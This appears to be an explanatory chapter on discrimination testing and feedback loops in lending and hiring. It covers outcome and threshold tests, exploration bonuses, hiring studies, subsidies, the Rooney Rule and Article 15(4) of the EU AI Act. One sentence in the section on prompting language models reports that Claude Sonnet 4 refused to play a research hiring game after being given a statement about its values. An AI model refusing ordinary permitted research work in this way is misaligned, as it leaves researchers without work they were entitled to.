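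This flexibility makes rulings hard to predict, and distorted data could still mislead a court about how much a practice achieves. The rules on direct discrimination are stricter. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics.

The defence of justification matters only if someone first shows that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website and receives an automatic refusal. The customer doesn't learn the reason and can't see how often the bank refuses other people from the same group. The bank may not know either, if it has never compared the groups.

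## Testing a track record and preventing the loop

An auditor finds from the lender's files that 30 of its 200 borrowers from S defaulted, compared with 12 of 200 from T. The managers see this as a reason to approve fewer people from S. A standard test for discrimination would support their conclusion, because under that test a group's high default rate is a sign that the lender has favoured the group.

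### The outcome test

Economists usually credit this "outcome test" to Gary Becker, who in 1957 described prejudice as a taste that costs money. A lender prejudiced against S rejects some applicants it would have approved if they belonged to T. Only unusually safe applicants from S get loans, so they should default less often than borrowers from T. A lower default rate for S suggests that the lender held S to a higher standard, and a higher rate suggests that it held S to a lower one. The auditor needs to know only each borrower's group and whether they repaid.

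The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this reasoning a logical fallacy. A default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved, but the lender's standard is visible only in those who barely qualified. This problem is called "infra-marginality". Suppose applicants have a 2%, 8% or 12% risk of default, and the lender approves anyone from T with a risk of up to 12%.

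| | T | S, same cut-off | S, cut-off of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at 2% risk | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved at 8% risk | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Approved at 12% risk | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Expected defaults | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| Default rate | 4% | 8% | 5.6% |
| Default rate of the riskiest borrowers | 12% | 12% | 8% |

When both groups face the same cut-off, borrowers from S default twice as often as other borrowers because more of them are close to it. When S faces a stricter cut-off, the lender discriminates against S, but the outcome test still suggests that it favours S. Comparing only the riskiest borrowers in each group gives the right answer in both cases.

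The lender can make that comparison because it has the scores, but an outside researcher usually knows only who got a loan. The threshold test estimates the cut-offs from other information about applicants, although its results depend on a statistical model of how risk varies within each group. According to the chapter, the cruder test also has some value, because a gap in average outcomes may lead an auditor to ask why so many people in one group are near the cut-off.

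### How choosing badly looks like favouritism

Looking at the cut-off doesn't help if the decision-maker didn't rank people and take the best. The careless employer in the earlier example hired 20 qualified people from T and 20 people from S at random. Of those hired, 90% from T and 48% from S succeeded, so the employer favoured S according to the outcome test. Comparing its least promising recruits leads to the same conclusion, because those from T had a 90% chance of success and those from S had a 30% chance.

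The employer did favour the 14 unqualified people it hired from S. But it also rejected 24 of S's 30 qualified applicants, compared with 10 of T's 30. The malicious employer, which hired only unqualified people from S, rejected all 30 of S's qualified applicants and would appear even more generous to S. The obvious way to correct favouritism is to hire fewer people from S, which is what the malicious employer wanted.

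An auditor could discover the mistake by comparing the qualifications of the people the employer rejected from each group. This comparison doesn't require outcomes, but it requires a measure of qualifications that is valid for S. A measure learned from the spoiled record would hide the mistake, and the similarity metric in individual fairness would have the same problem if it were learned from that record.

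If the order of applications caused the gap, as in the queue where the best men and the worst women came first, the auditor needs to know when each application arrived and whether anybody read it.

The most direct evidence would come from accepting some applicants at random. In the example, 48% of a random sample from either group would succeed, so the gap would disappear. The careless employer already has a random sample from S, so it needs only a random sample from T. Twenty people are too few for a precise comparison, and the employer would need about 200 from each group to estimate the difference in success rates to within 10 percentage points.

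### Accepting some people at random

Random acceptance is cheapest near the cut-off. Suppose a lender earns $500 from each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default, so it breaks even at a 10% risk of default. If it approves 100 random applicants whose predicted risk is 12%, it can expect to lose $10,000. If it approves 100 whose predicted risk is 30%, it can expect to lose $100,000.

The lender may also find that the system overestimated the risk for S. If only six of the first hundred borrowers default, the lender gains $20,000 instead of losing $10,000. If the true risk were 12%, six or fewer would default less than one time in 25, so even this small trial would provide some evidence that 12% is too high.

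Random acceptances can harm applicants as well as the lender. If the predicted default rate of 12% was right, about 12 borrowers default and may end up with less savings and a worse credit record. When the number of places is fixed, as in hiring, each random acceptance takes a place from someone who had a better score.

Testing only near the cut-off can't correct a large error. After the malicious employer's scheme, a system might predict a 30% chance of success for everyone in S, which would put even the qualified members far below the cut-off. To discover the error, the employer has to give everyone some chance of acceptance, just as the police can correct their crime records only if every area has some chance of a patrol. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that organisations rarely run such experiments and that they raise ethical concerns.

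Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a decision by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the example of a scholarship for students who score at least 85% on a test. Students just above and just below 85% are nearly identical, so a later difference in their earnings is probably due to the scholarship. A lender that charges more above a certain risk score could compare borrowers just above and just below that score to estimate how many defaults the higher rate causes. It would need many borrowers close to the cut-off, and the result would apply only to people like them.

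### A bonus for uncertainty

Exploration can be more selective than a lottery. An upper confidence bound is the highest value that is still plausible given the evidence, and an employer can rank people by this bound instead of by its best estimate:

score = estimate + α × uncertainty.

The second term is an exploration bonus, and α sets its size. The employer in the earlier example knows that 60% of its hires from T succeed, and without the bonus it would drop S after one failure in two trial hires. Two results are compatible with almost any success rate, so the upper bound for S is well above 60% and the employer tries more people from S.

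The bonus shrinks as results accumulate. If 40% of people from S succeed, the upper bound will fall below 60% after about 24 hires, assuming those hires also succeed at a 40% rate and α is 1.96, the usual value for a 95% confidence interval. By then, the employer will have had about five fewer successes than if it had hired from T. If 60% of people from S succeed, the employer loses no successes by exploring, and S avoids permanent exclusion.

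### Interviews at a large American firm

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Human recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications alone, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

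The researchers trained a supervised learning model on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and it picked those with the highest predictions. A second model started with the same predictions but added an exploration bonus,

1.96 × √[(x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄)],

where x stands for the applicant's characteristics, x̄ for their average and V for how much they vary in the training data. An applicant with an unusual background therefore got a larger bonus. Both models learned from new results after every 100 applications, and picked as many people as the recruiters had.

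| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The supervised model more than halved their share of interviews, while the exploring model more than doubled it. If the hiring rates are right, the firm would need about 2,000 interviews to fill 200 jobs using its recruiters, 740 using the exploring model and 625 using the supervised one. Exploration would therefore require roughly 115 more interviews than the supervised model, which would mostly take up employees' time. This difference is uncertain because the two models' hiring rates over time did not differ significantly.

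The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the models selected. This works only if recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data. That assumption is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and the firm's software gave them mostly standardised information.

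The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the applicants strict recruiters picked should have done better in interviews, but they didn't.

Li and colleagues also looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. Of those with above-average scores from the exploring model, 8.5% were hired, compared with 6.3% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its standard error, so it adds little evidence about quality.

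The study was not a live trial, and each model could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. Neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months, so the study doesn't show the exploring model correcting a mistaken estimate. In simulations where Black applicants' prospects steadily improved, the exploring model detected the change much sooner than the other model. When a minority group's prospects worsened, it chose far fewer people from that group, so an exploration bonus doesn't guarantee any group a share.

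The decision to hire someone is also the firm's own judgement, which may be biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among them, those whom recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating, but the sample is too small and selective to show whether the models found better workers.

American employers could face legal trouble if they used race in this way. Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and slightly lowered the estimated hiring rate.

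When a supervised model was also tested with a quota matching each group's share of applicants, only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. This is weaker evidence against quotas than it seems. Black and Hispanic people were about a fifth of those chosen, so even if the firm had hired none of them, a 30% success rate among the others would have produced about 24% overall. The quota applied to every group within each batch of 100 applications, with about five interviews to divide among the groups, and this rigidity probably explains much of the low success rate.

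### Paying firms to explore

A firm that will hire thousands of people can make up later for what it loses by exploring. In Komiyama and Noda's model, each firm hires only once, so the benefit of exploring goes to later firms. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose that a government subsidise exploration. For each candidate, the subsidy is the difference between the upper confidence bound on the candidate's skill and the firm's best estimate of it. A firm that wants to maximise skill plus subsidy will then choose the candidate with the highest upper bound.

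This prevents perpetual underestimation, but the payments never end. The bound on their total grows with the square root of the number of hires, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Komiyama and Noda's "hybrid" subsidy stops when it is no longer needed. The government pays only while

subsidy > a·σₓ‖θ̂‖.

The expression σₓ‖θ̂‖ is roughly how much estimated skill varies between candidates, and the government chooses the value of a. When a is 1, payments stop once the uncertainty about a candidate is smaller than this variation. After that, candidates from S will sometimes look best even if firms still slightly underrate the group, so firms keep learning without the subsidy. The total cost then hardly grows with the number of hires. In the simulations, the hybrid subsidy was much cheaper than the permanent one and led to slightly better hiring.

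Ending the subsidy at the right time addresses a weakness in the experiment with green and purple workers, where the gap mostly returned after subsidies of a fixed length. But Komiyama and Noda's model treats workers' skills as given, so it doesn't cover Coate and Loury's concern that people may invest less in their skills if employers will hire them anyway. Taxpayers fund the subsidy, and some candidates from T lose jobs they would otherwise have got.

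### The Rooney Rule

The Rooney Rule, which costs the government nothing, requires an employer to interview at least one minority candidate but lets it hire anyone. America's National Football League introduced the rule for head coaches and other senior jobs, and companies including Amazon and Facebook have adopted versions of it.

To study the rule, Komiyama and Noda added an interview to their model. Each firm invites two finalists and learns something about each that wasn't in their application. Without the rule, a firm that underrates S may always invite two people from T, so nobody from S is interviewed. With the rule, the finalist from S sometimes does well enough to be hired, and the result helps to correct the group's rating. This works well only if interviews are informative.

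The disadvantage is that the rule continues to do harm after firms have learned the truth. Suppose ten people from T and two from S apply, and the groups are equally skilled. The best two applicants will both come from T 68% of the time, and the rule then makes the firm replace one of them with a weaker candidate. This hurts the firm and the candidate who loses the interview. The total loss of skill grows in proportion to the number of hires, as it does under perpetual underestimation.

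In Komiyama and Noda's simulations, the permanent rule led to a greater loss of skill than no policy. Applying it to the first 100 of 1,000 hires and then dropping it produced better and fairer hiring. Their model assumes that firms invite to interview the member of S they rate most highly. An employer that wanted to comply only on paper could instead interview a weak candidate, as in the practice Dwork and colleagues described.

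### Estimating the outcomes of rejected people

A decision-maker needs to explore less if it can use each result to learn about people it has rejected. Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) fill in missing outcomes with predictions and work out how accurate the predictions must be. The true gap between two groups is guaranteed to be at most ω if the apparent gap and the bias from the predictions are each at most ω/2. This applies to gaps in qualifications and in the accuracy of decisions, but the condition for equal opportunity is stricter.

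Suppose the auditor will accept a true gap of 10 percentage points and the employer rejects 80% of each group. If the predictions for T are right on average, the predictions for rejected members of S can be off by at most 6.25 points on average. The 20-point error in the earlier example far exceeds this limit. To pass, the employer could improve its predictions or reject fewer people, which would leave fewer outcomes to predict.

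To estimate the error among rejected people, the method reweights the results of everyone accepted under the current policy or an earlier one. If five successive policies each gave a certain type of applicant a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one would have accepted such a person is 41%. This higher chance makes the estimate more stable than one based on the latest policy alone. The method rewards exploration because it has no results to reweight for a type of person whom no policy would accept.

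### Telling a language model to explore

Employers can't easily add a confidence bound to a language model that chooses candidates through conversation, but they can change its instructions. In the hiring game with four invented groups, Wu and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt:

- a request to be fair in its decisions;
- a statement that the assistant values equality and fairness, among other things;
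- a description of the city as one that values diversity;
- a bonus for variety in hiring.

The first three sometimes reduced sorting by group, but much less than the bonus did. With the bonus, every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would have, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the statement about its values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, had no significant effect on sorting in three of the four models tested. It reduced sorting in the fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, to a score of 0.91, still above the human players' 0.84.

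The bonus was generous. A successful hire earned one point, and each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. If each type of job came up ten times, spreading the groups evenly would earn about 27 bonus points over the game, compared with about 12 for giving each group its own type of job. Successful hires would earn an expected 36 points either way.

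Unlike an upper confidence bound, this bonus rewards variety regardless of what the model has learned. It can therefore reduce the number of successful hires when groups really differ, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result suggests that an employer should include diversity in the goal itself rather than rely on a general appeal to fairness.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models chose between options whose names could mislead them. Warning the models about this made them explore only slightly more, but adding an instruction to explore had a significant effect. When the names were helpful, both interventions usually made results worse.

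### Experimenting on applicants

In all these methods except reweighting and natural experiments, the decision-maker deliberately gives some people a decision other than the one that looks best. The ethical objection is that this uses those people to gather information for others' benefit, often without their knowledge. For example, a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan gets no compensation when the lender's later forecasts improve.

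One reply is that refusing to explore puts the risk on future members of S, who may be rejected for years because of a mistake that nobody will discover. They have not consented either, and they are harder to identify than a borrower who defaults.

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) gives a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on what the decision-maker will learn. The paper argues that when evidence is weak, always preferring the person who looks slightly better is unfair. If one job applicant has a grade average of 3.9 and another has 3.8, the first may be only slightly more likely to be the better worker. The paper's principle is that if A has a certain probability of being at least as good as B, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability.

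For a ranking, they require that

P(x is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the best k),

for every person x and every position k. Here φ runs from 0, which imposes no requirement, to 1, which is full fairness. Suppose an employer with one job believes there is a 60% chance that the candidate from T is better and a 40% chance that the candidate from S is. Ordinary ranking gives the job to T every time. Full fairness gives S a 40% chance, and setting φ to 0.5 guarantees S at least 20%.

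On this view, the candidate from S gets a chance because the evidence doesn't justify ruling them out, and any information the employer gains is a by-product. Singh and colleagues present the principle as an axiom, so someone who thinks a slightly stronger candidate always deserves the job can reject it. The principle also depends on the employer knowing how uncertain its own estimates are. If a spoiled record has made a system confident that everyone in S is unqualified, they get almost no chance under the principle.

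Singh and colleagues tested their approach on recommendations of research papers at a 2020 conference, where half the users received fairer rankings. They found that a high level of fairness made the recommendations only slightly less useful. But giving a paper a poor position does much less harm than making someone miss out on a job.

The strength of the objection depends on how much harm results if the exploratory decision turns out badly. An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of the applicant's time, so Li and colleagues' approach is fairly easy to defend. A loan that ends in default can do lasting harm, and releasing a dangerous prisoner can harm people who had no part in the decision. Since a lender expects to profit from the information it gains, it could take on some of the borrower's risk by making exploratory loans smaller or cheaper and by not reporting defaults on them to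 credit agencies.

### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers feedback loops in "high-risk" AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and some kinds of policing.

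The duty falls on providers, meaning organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and then sell it or put it into service under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, while one that buys a model is usually a "deployer" with lighter duties, such as monitoring the system and making sure that any input data it controls are suitable and representative.

The article doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could try reweighting, exploration or another approach. If a lender never retrains its system but trusts it more after each default that the system helped to cause, the article may not cover the loop, because the system itself has learned nothing. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it once a year and release a new version.

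The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Most systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.
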